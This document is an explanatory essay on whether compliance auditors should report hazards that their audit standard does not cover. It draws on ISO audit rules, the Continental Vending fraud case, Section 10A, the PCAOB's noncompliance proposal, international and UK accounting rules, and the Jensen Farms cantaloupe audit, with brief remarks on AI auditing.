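# When a compliance auditor should flag harms that no clause of the standard covers

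## What an audit covers and what an auditor can do about the rest

In a compliance audit, an outside party checks an organisation against written criteria, called the standard, and reports the result. The criteria may come from a law, an industry code, a checklist or the organisation's own policy. Accountants audit company accounts this way, certifiers audit factories and food plants, and engineers audit dams. A newer group of people and firms, AI auditors, examines artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the companies that build them.

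An auditor who came to check wage records may notice a cracked column. If no clause of the standard requires anyone to assess the column, the danger is an uncovered harm. Whether the auditor should speak up, and to whom, depends first on what the auditor agreed to do and for whom. So does the question of who is liable if the auditor stays quiet and the column fails.

### How an audit works

ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), is the International Organization for Standardization's general guide for auditors. It defines the "audit client" as whoever requests the audit, which can be a regulator, a customer or the audited organisation itself. The auditor and client agree on the scope, which sets the sites, activities and period the audit will cover. The auditor then gathers evidence from interviews, records and direct observation, nearly always from a sample, and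 compares it with the standard. Each comparison yields a finding that the organisation does or does not conform, and the auditor bases a conclusion on the findings as a whole.

A financial auditor expresses that conclusion as a signed opinion. A certifier issues a certificate under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a rulebook for bodies that certify management systems (an organisation's arrangements for controlling, for example, quality or workplace safety). Standards Malaysia's *Conformity assessment* (2017) adopts it unchanged as a national standard. Certification normally runs in three-year cycles, with a surveillance audit in each year between full audits, and the certificate has to name the activities and sites it covers. The American National Standards Institute's guide *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* adds that an accreditation body checks certifiers against the same rulebook, including certifiers of AI management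 systems.

Many more people rely on a certificate than arrange it. The rulebook's list of them includes the certifier's clients, their customers, public authorities, campaign groups and consumers. The audited organisation usually pays for the certification, which the rulebook classes as a potential threat to impartiality. So the worker or shopper whom an uncovered harm would injure is often not a party to the contract.

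Professional accountants use ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), to check claims other than past financial results. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, written for the AI audit firm BABL AI, describes the standard's five roles. One party is responsible for what is being examined, one measures it, one commissions the engagement, an independent practitioner gives a conclusion, and the intended users rely on that conclusion. One organisation may fill several roles, but it cannot be both the practitioner and the responsible party.

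How far readers can rely on such a conclusion depends on the level of assurance. With reasonable assurance, which is high but short of certainty, the practitioner states positively that the claim is fairly stated. With limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether anything came up to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to change a decision by someone relying on the report. This depends on the kind of error as well as its size, so a £500 bribe might be material in a large company's accounts even though a misplaced £500 would not be. A danger to bystanders counts only if the report's readers would care about it when making their decisions.

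### Four ways a harm goes uncovered

Sometimes an audit doesn't cover a harm because the contract excluded it. For example, a clothing brand may buy an inspection of working hours and fire exits but not of the building's structure. Structural hazards are familiar and a standard for them may well exist, but nobody hired the auditor to apply it. This gap is the easiest to close during the audit, because the client and auditor can amend their agreement. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the audit team leader to raise with the client any need for a change of scope that becomes apparent on site, though the client may not agree to pay for the extra work.

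In other cases the contract's scope is adequate, but the standard omits a known hazard. For example, a checklist for buyers of industrial land lists fuel and solvents but omits a family of chemicals that toxicologists already consider harmful. Such omissions can occur because committees write standards slowly and by consensus; the edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 in use today dates from 2015. They can also be deliberate, for instance when the law does not yet class a substance as hazardous. An auditor who adds the substance anyway makes one client's audit stricter than a competitor's, and the client will ask what authority the auditor has to do so.

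A standard can also mention the hazard but leave the threshold to judgement. For example, an engineer must certify that a dam is stable, but the rules set no minimum margin of safety. Auditors have the most discretion in this case, because they can fail the dam without going beyond the standard, but they also have the least protection, because the judgement is their own. AI audits have run into the same difficulty. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits, but according to Brown, criteria for the behaviour of the platforms' algorithms were largely missing. Each audit firm developed its own criteria from the text of the law and in-house tests of what was sufficient.

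The remaining gap is hazards that nobody foresaw. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Developers had assumed that models which only output text could not act as agents, so no internal audit had tested whether they could. Such hazards can arise without any change to the model. For example, a model that can write code may pose no biological risk until someone else releases a capable tool for biological design.

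Manheim and colleagues conclude that fixed standards do harm in a field changing this fast, and they propose a standing board that would keep revising audit methods. Such a board would shorten the delay between the discovery of a hazard and the addition of a clause that covers it, but it could hardly eliminate the delay. In the meantime, the auditors already inside the company may be the only people in a position to notice the hazard.

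### Looking and reporting

The duty to look and the duty to report get mixed up in arguments about what an auditor "should have done". A duty to look is an obligation to search for a kind of problem, while a duty to report is an obligation to tell someone about a problem once the auditor knows of it or suspects it. The standard doesn't require the wage inspector to examine columns, but an inspector who sees a crack in one may still have a duty to report it.

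Looking for harms the standard doesn't cover takes far more work than reporting those that turn up. Looking takes time and expertise on every audit, including the many where there is nothing to find. The auditor may also lack the expertise, and ISO advises auditors to take on only work they are competent to do. Reporting takes time only when a problem turns up, and it requires less skill. For example, an inspector who knows nothing about concrete can still report a crack and say that an engineer should look at it.

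The objection to a duty to report without a duty to look is that it rewards auditors for not looking, since they have to report only what they notice. Lawmakers and courts can address this by extending the duty to what a careful auditor would have noticed during the agreed work, or by requiring further enquiry once there are warning signs. Both remedies bring back part of the duty to look, and much of the dispute over uncovered harms is about how large that part should be.

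### General guidance on findings outside the standard

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a nonconformity, the finding that can lead to an organisation losing its certificate, to be "recorded against a specific requirement". An auditor therefore cannot record a harm as a nonconformity if no requirement covers it. The auditor may instead record it as an "opportunity for improvement", unless the certification scheme's rules forbid this. In ISO/IEC 17021-1, "may" indicates permission, so the auditor can also leave the harm out.

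The clause on urgent danger is stronger. Where the evidence suggests "an immediate and significant risk (e.g. safety)", the team leader must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier, who may then alter the scope or stop the audit. The clause does not limit this duty to risks that breach a requirement. It seems to cover risks outside the audit criteria, because the rulebook applies to audits of every kind of management system, including many with no safety clauses, and safety is the one example given. ISO does define audit evidence as information relevant to the audit criteria, so on a narrower reading, a building crack noticed during a wage audit would not be evidence. Even on the broader reading, the risk must be both immediate and significant, which a slow leak of chemicals into groundwater might not be, and the clause does not mention public authorities.

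ISO 19011 is a guidance standard. Under the 2025 draft of its current edition, ISO (2025), an auditor should note any concern outside the audit scope and report it to the team leader, "for possible communication to the audit client and auditee". The word "possible" leaves the team leader to decide whether to pass the concern on. This guidance covers only concerns outside the scope, but a danger can be within the scope, for example in the workshop being audited, even if no clause of the standard mentions it. For that case, the draft gives only the general guidance that the team should address new risks "accordingly". It is firmer on urgent dangers, which the auditor should report to the audited organisation without delay.

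The two documents agree on confidentiality. Under the ISO draft, auditors should disclose nothing to other parties without the client's explicit approval, unless the law requires disclosure. Under the Standards Malaysia text, auditors need the client's written consent, except where the law or the rulebook itself requires disclosure.

ISAE 3000 addresses the problem before the work starts. The practitioner must be satisfied that the criteria are suitable, which, according to Brown, means relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Because the criteria must be complete, a practitioner who sees that they omit a serious danger has a ground for objecting to them. The standard remains in force for engagements outside financial audit and sustainability reporting, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025), and IAASB (2026) has amended its provisions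 on the use of outside experts for engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

That ground is weakest where the standard is best established, because criteria from recognised bodies are presumed suitable. It is stronger for criteria written for a single engagement, as Brown reports most AI auditing criteria still are. Once the audit is under way, the auditor's conclusion is about whether a particular claim is materially misstated. Omitting a danger does not make the claim materially misstated unless the omission itself is misleading.

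### What the auditor can do, and at what cost

The possible responses run roughly from the most private to the most public.

1. Note it in the working papers. This costs a few minutes and breaches no confidence. It also warns nobody, and it creates a dated record that the auditor knew. If the auditor does nothing more, that page may become the claimant's best exhibit.

2. Tell the client. The usual route starts with the site manager and goes up to the board if the manager does nothing, a process known as escalation. The price is goodwill and perhaps next year's contract; ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists the threat of replacement among the pressures on an auditor's impartiality. If a buyer commissioned the audit of a supplier, client and audited organisation are different parties, and the contract determines which of them the auditor may tell.

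3. Put it in the report. The warning now reaches everyone entitled to read the document, and there is no breach of confidence so long as the report goes only to them. The client may dispute the entry. Readers may also assume that the auditor searched for all dangers of that sort, which is a larger promise than the auditor made.

4. Qualify or withhold the opinion or certificate. This hurts, because the client usually needs the document. But a certifier is supposed to certify where there is sufficient evidence of conformity, and one who refuses an organisation that meets every requirement invites an appeal and a claim for breach of contract. The response fits best where the standard left the threshold to judgement.

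5. Resign. The auditor loses the fee and possibly faces a claim for unfinished work. Unless the auditor gives reasons, outsiders learn little, and the organisation is free to hire someone less observant.

6. Tell an authority. The warning reaches someone with power to stop the activity. Without the client's consent or a law that requires or permits the disclosure, it is a breach of confidentiality, and the auditor risks a lawsuit and the trust of other clients. Even where the law compels a certifier to disclose, the Standards Malaysia text requires it to tell the client what it released, unless the law forbids that as well.

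7. Tell the public. The auditor faces the same breach in front of a larger audience, with a possible defamation claim if the warning proves wrong. Publishing the details of some dangers, such as a security flaw, can also help people who want to exploit them.

An auditor need not try these responses in order. A ceiling that may fall this afternoon justifies a call to the authorities before anyone drafts a report. The sixth response is a bigger step than the others because it usually means giving information to people the contract does not allow to receive it, which the first five can all avoid. ISO/IEC 17021-1 justifies confidentiality on the grounds that organisations open their files to certifiers because certifiers keep the contents private. That is a good reason to give a client time to investigate a doubtful reading, but a poor reason to stay silent about an imminent danger to people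 who never agreed to the secrecy.

Certifiers can also alert buyers by suspending a certificate while keeping the reasons private, because they must tell anyone who asks whether a given certificate is valid, barring exceptional cases. The rules must still provide grounds for the suspension.

### Routes to liability

An auditor can become liable in four main ways, and the details vary by country. Under the contract, a client can sue an auditor who did less than the agreed work or disclosed confidential information, but a clear scope clause is a good defence against complaints about work that was never agreed. Both clients and people outside the contract can sue for negligence. They have to show that the auditor owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused their loss, and the duty is often the hardest part to prove for someone the auditor never met. A licensing or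 accreditation body can suspend or expel an auditor for poor work even if it injured no one, and some regulators can impose fines. Criminal liability usually requires more than missing a hazard, such as signing a certificate the auditor knows to be false or ignoring a statutory duty to report, though some countries also prosecute gross negligence that causes death. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to hold insurance or reserves to cover liabilities from their work, but insurers commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so an auditor who knowingly signs a false certificate may have to pay any damages without an insurer's help.

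## Company accounts: compliance as a defence and the duty to report illegal acts

The law on what auditors must do when they learn unwelcome facts is most developed for company accounts. American accountants work under generally accepted accounting principles, which govern how a company presents its finances, and generally accepted auditing standards, which govern how an auditor gathers evidence about them. Neither set of rules lists every fact that a reader of the accounts would want to know. In the 1960s three accountants kept quiet about one such fact and, when prosecutors charged them, argued that they had followed the rules.

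### The footnote in the Continental Vending case

The leading decision on that argument is *United States v. Simon* (1969), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The case concerned Continental Vending Machine Corporation and its president, Harold Roth. Roth also ran Valley Commercial Corporation, a small lender with an office on Continental's premises, and owned about a quarter of each company. From mid-1957 Continental lent money to Valley, which lent it to Roth for his personal stock market dealings. Valley's debt to Continental usually fell before each financial year ended and rose again afterwards. But at the end of September 1962 Valley owed $3.5 million, and by the following February it owed $3.9 million. Valley could not repay Continental because Roth could not repay Valley.

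The accountants, from Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery, conceded that they knew of Roth's borrowing before they certified the accounts. Carl Simon, the partner in charge, had agreed to certify if Roth put up adequate collateral and Continental's board approved the transactions. Two days before the certification date, the company's lawyer told Simon and a colleague that the board had disapproved of the loans, but the accountants certified the accounts anyway.

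Note 2 to the balance sheet disclosed that Valley owed Continental money and that "marketable securities" more than covered the debt, net of what Continental owed Valley. It omitted that the money had gone to Roth, and that about 80% of the securities were Continental's own shares and debentures, which would lose their value if Continental got into trouble. The subtraction was also wrong. Valley had pledged Continental's notes to two banks, so Continental could not set one debt against the other. On 15 February 1963 the collateral was worth at most $2.98 million, just enough to cover the net figure of about $2.9 million but some $900,000 short of the full debt. Continental mailed the accounts five days later. By 25 February the collateral was worth $395,000, and two days after that the government padlocked the plant.

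A jury convicted Simon and two colleagues of conspiracy and of mailing a false statement. The judge fined Simon $7,000 and the others $5,000 each, and sent none of them to prison. None of the three stood to gain financially from the deception. Prosecutors argued that they wanted to hide the firm's failure to act on the loans in earlier years. They supported this with a 1958 memorandum from the firm's own files, in which an audit manager noted that Continental's payments seemed to have no purpose except to provide Valley with cash.

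Eight eminent accountants testified for the defence. They thought that Note 2 complied with professional standards apart from the subtraction, and that the standards did not require it to disclose what the collateral consisted of or how the debt had grown since the year end. Seven of the eight thought it would have been inappropriate to mention Roth's borrowing at all. They argued that a balance sheet describes the company under audit, and that a debt with good collateral is a good asset whatever the borrower did with the money. They also worried that if accountants had to disclose where this loan went, people might conclude that they had to trace every loan to an affiliated company, which would usually waste time and money.

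The defence asked the trial judge to instruct the jury that it could convict only if the accounts were unfair under accounting principles and the accountants had wilfully disregarded those principles. The judge refused, and instead told jurors to decide whether the accounts as a whole "fairly presented" Continental's position and, if not, whether the accountants had acted in good faith. The judge described proof that they had complied with professional standards as "very persuasive but not necessarily conclusive" evidence of good faith.

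Judge Henry Friendly, writing for the appeals court, upheld that instruction. He reasoned that accounting principles cover the usual case, in which nothing suggests that the managers are dishonest. An accountant who has reason to think they are dishonest must find out. If the suspicion proves right, the accountant must disclose the wrong, unless the company has put it right and taken steps to prevent a repetition. Lybrand had already promised to investigate, since its engagement letter committed the firm to extend its procedures if suspicions arose. Friendly added that if certification did not imply that, as far as the accountants knew, insiders had not looted the company, public reliance on it would be "a snare and a delusion".

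### How far the reasoning reaches beyond fraud

Friendly answered the worry about precedent by separating the duty to investigate, which arose only from suspicion, from the duty to report. The court assumed that accountants ordinarily need not investigate what an affiliate does with borrowed money, or even disclose a loan to a shared officer that they happen to discover. These accountants had to report because they already knew that the president was taking enough money from the company to threaten its solvency.

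Part of this argument would apply to any audit. Every standard rests on assumptions about the usual case, and an auditor who learns that one is false can no longer rely on the absence of a clause. The argument from the signature is harder to transfer, because different signatures imply different things. Suppose an accountant counting stock in a warehouse learns that the sprinklers don't work. An opinion on the accounts implies nothing about sprinklers, so *Simon* gives no reason to mention them. But if the accounts describe the stock as fully insured, and the policy is void without working sprinklers, saying nothing would help mislead the reader and the case would be close to *Simon*. A fire-safety certificate for the same warehouse would imply a good deal about sprinklers even if the certifier's checklist left them out. The court did not consider audits of that kind, but its reasoning applies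 better to them than to most dangers an accountant might notice.

Three features of the decision weaken it as a precedent for harms other than fraud. Prosecutors had to prove that Note 2 was false or misleading and that the accountants knew it, so the case concerned a half-truth rather than silence. The expert witnesses could cite no specific rule against disclosure, only the need for honest judgement, and Friendly relied on the absence of such a rule. An auditor whose standard expressly excludes a subject would have a better defence. Friendly also limited the duty to wrongdoing far larger than a "minor peccadillo".

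In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a negligence case that involved no dishonesty, the same appeals court held tug owners liable for barges and cargo lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that would have picked up weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution, and that courts must decide what care requires. An injured bystander could use this argument against an auditor who followed an inadequate checklist. But the bystander would first have to show that the auditor owed them a duty of care, and courts tend to give a profession's written standards more weight than a trade's habits.

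The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gave those standards a great deal of weight in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Arthur Young & Company* (1979). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had sued an accounting firm that audited some of the ventures of Jack Burke, a fraudulent oil and gas promoter. It complained that the firm had worked "with blinders on" and should have done more to reveal the risks to investors. The court assumed for the sake of argument that negligence was enough for liability, but still ruled for the firm because it had complied with auditing standards in good faith. The court thought the SEC's position would go far towards making accountants insurers of their clients' honesty. It read *Simon* as a case about accountants who consciously hide a material fact, and assumed, without deciding,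 that the same rule might apply to an accountant who deliberately refuses to learn one.

The two decisions are more consistent than they first appear. Complying with auditing standards, which define how thoroughly to look, protected a firm that had not found the fraud. The defendants in the other case knew of the looting and wrote a footnote that avoided mentioning it, and complying with accounting principles, which define what to disclose, did not protect them. The later ruling is narrower because the SEC was asking only for an injunction, which trial judges have wide discretion to refuse.

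The Ninth Circuit added that if the SEC wanted to conscript accountants, Congress would have to pass a "conscription bill". In a speech that year, the SEC conceded that people found it satisfying to think of accountants as free from federal conscription, but declined to debate whether the court was right. Congress passed a limited version of such a bill sixteen years later.

### Section 10A, step by step

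Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in December 1995, is in Title 15 of the U.S. Code and applies to audits of companies that file accounts with the SEC. Every audit must include procedures that give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts with a direct and material effect on the figures. It must also include procedures to identify material dealings with related parties, such as Continental's loans to Valley.

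A duty to report arises when the auditor becomes aware of information indicating that an illegal act may have occurred. At this stage, the act need not seem material to the accounts. The definition of an illegal act covers breaches of any law and any regulation with the force of law, so breaking a factory-safety rule counts as much as accounting fraud. The auditor must determine whether the act is likely to have happened and, if so, how it could affect the accounts, including through fines, penalties and damages. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must tell the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable and make sure that the audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the audit, is adequately informed.

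Most cases should end there. The auditor has to go further only if it concludes that the illegal act materially affects the accounts, that senior managers have not taken timely and appropriate action and the board has not made them do so, and that this failure will probably lead the auditor to depart from the standard audit report or resign. It must then report these conclusions directly to the board.

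If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor hasn't received the copy by then, it may resign, but either way it must send its own report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday. The SEC can impose a civil penalty on an auditor who wilfully fails to send the report.

In return, no private party can hold an accounting firm liable for any finding, conclusion or statement in a report that it makes to the SEC under these provisions. Under that wording, a client cannot win damages for a mistaken report, and the statute sets no good-faith condition. The protection does not stop the SEC or a prosecutor from acting, and shareholders can still sue the firm for missing the fraud or for saying nothing about it. It covers only reports from the last stage of the process, so an auditor who skips the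 earlier stages and tells the SEC about an illegal act that is not material to the accounts gets no protection from this clause.

An individual auditor may also take information directly to the SEC as a whistleblower, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The auditor must reasonably believe either that disclosure is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is about to obstruct an investigation. Otherwise, the auditor may go to the SEC 120 days after raising the matter with the audit committee or certain senior officers.

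Little of this concerns danger to the public. Suppose an accountant learns that a client's plant is discharging a solvent into a river. If the discharge breaches the plant's permit, the accountant has to tell management and the audit committee. If the likely fines and damages are small compared with the company's profits, the accountant's duty under Section 10A ends there, even if people downstream drink the water. If no law restricts the solvent, there is no illegal act and the duty never begins. Accredited food auditors in the United States, by contrast, must notify the regulator of a serious risk to public health whether or not anyone has broken a law.

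### How often auditors use it

Auditors rarely reach the last stage. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) puts the average at about five reports a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 reports from all the public companies in the United States. Agencies normally need official approval for a reporting requirement, but not if it affects fewer than ten respondents a year. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025) explains that the agency therefore let its approval for these reports expire in 2021. It asked for a renewal only because the number might someday reach ten.

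The early years are better documented because a member of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to look into them. The GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) counted six reports up to December 1999 and another 23 by 15 May 2003. The SEC investigated all 29. By then it had brought actions against eight of the companies, was still investigating ten, and had closed eleven cases without formal action, some because the company had corrected the problem or gone out of business. GAO's examples of illegal acts are all accounting matters, such as recognising revenue improperly and failing to disclose the cost of stock options.

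Representatives of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's national body, told GAO that auditors file few reports with the SEC because managers or directors usually deal with an illegal act once the auditor raises it. The SEC agrees that the law gives auditors extra leverage over managers. If the law works this way, most of its benefit won't show up in the number of reports.

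The count would also be low if auditors avoided drawing the conclusions that oblige them to report, and there is some evidence that this happened. By May 2003 the SEC had filed seven actions against auditors for allegedly failing to report, about one for every four reports it had received. Six had ended in settlements. In five, the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC, and in the sixth they paid monetary penalties. Seven cases are too few to show how common such failures were, and outside researchers can't determine this because the reports are confidential.

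### Laws with a direct effect and all other laws

Section 10A leaves most of the detail to auditing standards. For public companies, these come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress set up the board in 2002, and some proposals for auditing AI developers would copy it. The relevant standard, AS 2405, *Illegal Acts by Clients*, has stayed largely the same since 1988, according to the PCAOB's project page. It defines illegal acts as violations of laws or government regulations, as quoted in a PCAOB staff bulletin.

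AS 2405 divides laws according to how a violation would affect the accounts. Tax and pension laws have a direct effect, since a company that breaks them will usually report the wrong tax bill or pension cost. The auditor must look for material violations of these laws as carefully as for any other error or fraud. Laws on workplace safety, pollution, data privacy and competition have an indirect effect. Breaking them changes the accounts only later, if a regulator imposes a fine or a victim sues. An audit doesn't normally include procedures to detect such violations, but the auditor must respond to those that come to light.

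The law firm Sidley (2023) gives the usual justification, which is that violations arising from a company's operations are further removed from its financial reporting and auditors are unlikely to come across them. Accountants also have no special skill at judging whether a machine guard or a chemical store complies with the law. But AS 2405 classifies laws without regard to the size of the eventual loss, so a chemical spill that bankrupts the company counts as indirect, while a tax error just large enough to be material counts as direct.

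### The 2023 proposal on noncompliance

In June 2023 the PCAOB proposed to replace AS 2405 with a new standard on noncompliance with laws and regulations, or NOCLAR. Two of its five members voted against the proposal. The new standard would have abolished the distinction between direct and indirect effects (PCAOB, 2023). Auditors would have had to identify every law whose violation "could reasonably have" a material effect on the accounts, assess the risk that the company was breaking those laws, and carry out procedures to identify signs of violations.

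Under the proposal, the auditor would have had to learn how management keeps track of the law, and ask managers, the audit committee and internal auditors specific questions. An auditor who found a sign of a violation would have had to tell management and the audit committee, assess whether a violation was likely, and report the result to them. The proposal also covered audits of brokers and dealers, which fall outside Section 10A.

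The board based its case on losses to investors. Its staff had found that violations of indirect laws, such as those on money laundering and the environment, can bring substantial fines. One member's speech, the PCAOB's *Statement on Proposed New Standard Regarding Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations*, cited the bank Wells Fargo, which had agreed the month before to pay investors $1 billion to settle a class action. Another speech, the PCAOB's *A Return to Roots*, called the two categories "outdated and hard-to-justify", and the board reported that investors found the distinction confusing. An investor who reads a clean audit report may well assume that the auditor checked for lawbreaking that could ruin the company.

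Campaign groups hoped for more than investor protection. Americans for Financial Reform (2024) argued that violations of environmental and workplace rules endanger workers and communities, and that more vigilant auditors would lead companies to repair the damage sooner. In its *Climate Comment to PCAOB on Noncompliance with Laws and Regulations*, the consumer group Public Citizen asked specifically for an affirmative duty to investigate what oil and gas companies will have to spend on dismantling wells and equipment. It accused the companies of using accounting principles to keep that cost off their balance sheets.

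The proposal would have helped workers and neighbours only in some cases. It covered violations of law, so it would not have applied to a dangerous practice that no law forbids. The potential cost to the company also had to be large. If a hazard at a big company might kill two people and lead to a $100,000 fine, the size of the fine would not have made it material to the accounts. The auditor would still have reported mainly to the managers and directors, since the proposal created no general duty to warn the people in danger.

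Audit firms objected to the scale of the search. RSM, a mid-sized firm, argued that the work would go beyond an audit of financial statements, because auditors would have to consider operational, environmental, privacy and other laws and judge whether each could have a material effect. A large company operates under thousands of legal requirements in dozens of countries. Even if few of them turned out to be important, the objection was serious because someone would have to review them all to find those few, and accountants would often need lawyers to do it.

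EY (2023), one of the four largest firms, focused on the threshold and wanted auditors to identify only those laws whose violation would have a "probable" material effect. Accountants already use that term when deciding whether to record a possible loss. EY objected that "could reasonably have" was undefined and would bring in more laws. It was right about the second point, but the additional laws include the ones that matter most to anyone worried about disasters. Suppose that breaking a certain safety rule usually leads to a small fine but, one time in twenty, causes an explosion that ruins the company. A material effect is not probable, so the auditor could ignore that rule under EY's wording.

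The firms' trade body, the Center for Audit Quality (2023), supported improving AS 2405 as long as the changes set out principles and let auditors concentrate on the areas of greatest risk. The two sides agreed that auditors should respond to violations they come across, but disagreed about how much auditors should do to find violations of laws outside areas such as tax and pensions, and about who should bear the cost.

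### Shelved, dropped and revived

The board set the project aside in November 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Ho (2026) reports in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* that it also set aside a plan to make audit firms disclose performance metrics. New leaders then took over the PCAOB and published their first agenda in May 2026. It kept only a technology project from their predecessors' agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026).

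NOCLAR was back under consideration within weeks. On 23 June 2026 the board asked the public which standards it should work on, and listed AS 2405 among the candidates. The *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' trade body, recommended giving priority to NOCLAR and fraud. The firms may prefer to help write a narrower standard now than to face a future board that could revive the 2023 text. The PCAOB's *All Academics Updates* (2026) records that the board updated its agenda on 30 September.

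By November 2026 the project was back on the list of standards under active development, and staff were still evaluating comments and developing a project plan. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* describes the aim as a "scalable, risk-based approach" that fits with Section 10A and, where appropriate, with the international auditing standard on the subject. The board used the same phrase for the project that produced the 2023 proposal, so the phrase is little guide to whether the board will keep the distinction between direct and indirect effects. A new standard would need a board vote and then SEC approval, and until then auditors will continue to apply the 1988 distinction.

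### The international ethics code

Accountants in many other countries follow an ethics code from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). Since July 2017, the code has included rules on non-compliance with laws and regulations (NOCLAR). These rules cover what an accountant should do after coming across a violation. They don't require accountants to search for violations or to know more law than the engagement calls for.

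The IESBA rules cover laws with a direct effect on the accounts, and laws that are fundamental to the company's business or that it must follow to avoid material penalties. Examples include laws on environmental protection and public health and safety. An auditor who suspects a violation must raise it with management and, where appropriate, the board, and must advise them to put it right and to report it where the law or the public interest requires. The auditor must then decide whether the company's response is adequate. If it isn't, possible next steps include resigning and telling an appropriate authority.

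The code allows the auditor to tell that authority even when no law requires it, and doing so does not count as a breach of the profession's duty of confidentiality. The decision depends mainly on how much harm the violation may do to investors, creditors, employees or the general public. One of the code's examples is a company likely to sell products harmful to public health or safety. If a violation is imminent and would cause substantial harm, the auditor may go to the authority immediately, without first taking the usual steps. So an auditor may act on a danger to employees or customers even if its financial effect on the company is too small to be material under Section 10A.

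The permission still depends on a violation of law, so it wouldn't help an auditor who is worried about a lawful but dangerous discharge. And although a professional body can promise not to discipline its members, it can't stop a client from suing them. The code's factors for the auditor to consider therefore include whether the law gives whistleblowers credible protection from liability and retaliation, and the code doesn't permit disclosures that would break the law. When the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants adopted its own version in 2022, it left out the permission to go to an authority without the client's consent. It is hard to establish how often accountants elsewhere have used the permission, but the Center for Audit Quality (2026) reported in May that IESBA had begun a survey for a review of how the rules have worked in practice.

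### The duty of bank auditors in the United Kingdom

British law goes further for auditors of banks and other regulated financial firms. The Banking Act 1987 allowed them to pass information to the Bank of England, then the banking regulator, without breaching their duties to the client. In 1991 regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International after the discovery of massive fraud. Lord Justice Bingham, who led the official inquiry, recommended turning the permission into a duty, and the government did so in 1994.

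The current rules come from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and regulations made under it in 2001. An auditor who reasonably believes that the firm may have broken a regulatory requirement must tell the regulator if the breach may be materially significant to the regulator's decision on whether to act. The duty also applies if the auditor finds information suggesting that the firm may no longer meet the conditions for its licence, or believes that the firm may be unable to stay in business. Unlike an American auditor under Section 10A, the auditor doesn't have to wait for the board to respond.

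The British test of significance is also different. American auditors ask whether an illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, while British auditors ask whether the regulator would want to know. A bank that treats its customers badly or has weak controls may have accurate accounts, and its auditor may still have to report these problems. The test works because each firm has a regulator with published rules and powers to enforce them, so an auditor can reasonably judge what that regulator would consider important. An auditor who finds a danger that no authority is responsible for would have no regulator's rules to judge it by.

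The British protection from liability is broader than the American one. An auditor who gives the regulator information or an opinion breaches no duty if they act in good faith and reasonably believe it is relevant to the regulator's work. This covers voluntary disclosures as well as compulsory ones, so an auditor who is unsure whether the duty to report applies can report anyway. The duty to report does not require auditors to search for breaches beyond their normal audit work.

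In August 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two main financial regulators, fined the accounting firm PwC £15 million for failing to report suspected fraud at London Capital & Finance, which sold high-risk bonds to the public. It was the FCA's first fine against an audit firm. While PwC was auditing the company's 2016 accounts, a senior person there behaved aggressively towards the auditors, and the company gave them inaccurate and misleading information. PwC came to suspect fraud but did not tell the FCA, and eventually satisfied itself that the accounts were accurate. London Capital & Finance collapsed in January 2019, owing money to more than 11,000 people. The FCA found that PwC should have reported its suspicions as soon as possible, whatever it later concluded about the accounts.

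## Jensen Farms: a food hazard noted but not scored

In July 2011 a food-safety auditor visited Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in south-eastern Colorado. He noted on the front page of his report that the water for washing the melons contained no antimicrobial (a chemical such as chlorine that kills bacteria). He took off no points for this and rated the packing plant "superior". Within weeks its melons were causing the deadliest American outbreak of food poisoning in over 25 years.

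### Two audits and a second-hand potato washer

The brothers Eric and Ryan Jensen ran the farm. Bill Marler, the lawyer for many of the victims, writes in *Three Years Since People Died from Cantaloupe* that their distributor, Frontera Produce, later said it would not have marketed their melons without a certificate from the audit company Primus Labs. Primus did about 15,000 audits a year, mostly of fresh produce. A plant failed if it scored below 80% or had a single "egregious" failing. Primus subcontracted both Jensen audits to Bio Food Safety.

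In August 2010 the subcontractor's president, Jerry Walzel, gave the plant 95%, which also counted as "superior". At the time, the plant washed and chilled its melons in a hydrocooler, which recirculated water with added chlorine. In July 2011 the brothers replaced the hydrocooler with a used potato-washing line. The new line scrubbed the melons with brushes and sprayed them with city water, which contained only the chlorine the city had added, according to Food Poisoning Bulletin's *After Listeria Outbreak Jensen Farms Owners Sue Auditor Primus*.

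Another of the subcontractor's auditors, James DiIorio, inspected the plant on 25 July 2011. He spent just over four hours there and recorded three "major deficiencies": wooden packing tables (which can harbour bacteria), no hot water for washing hands, and doors left open to pests. His minor findings included stickers in the wrong place on pest-control devices. The plant scored 96%, one point more than it had scored when it was chlorinating its water.

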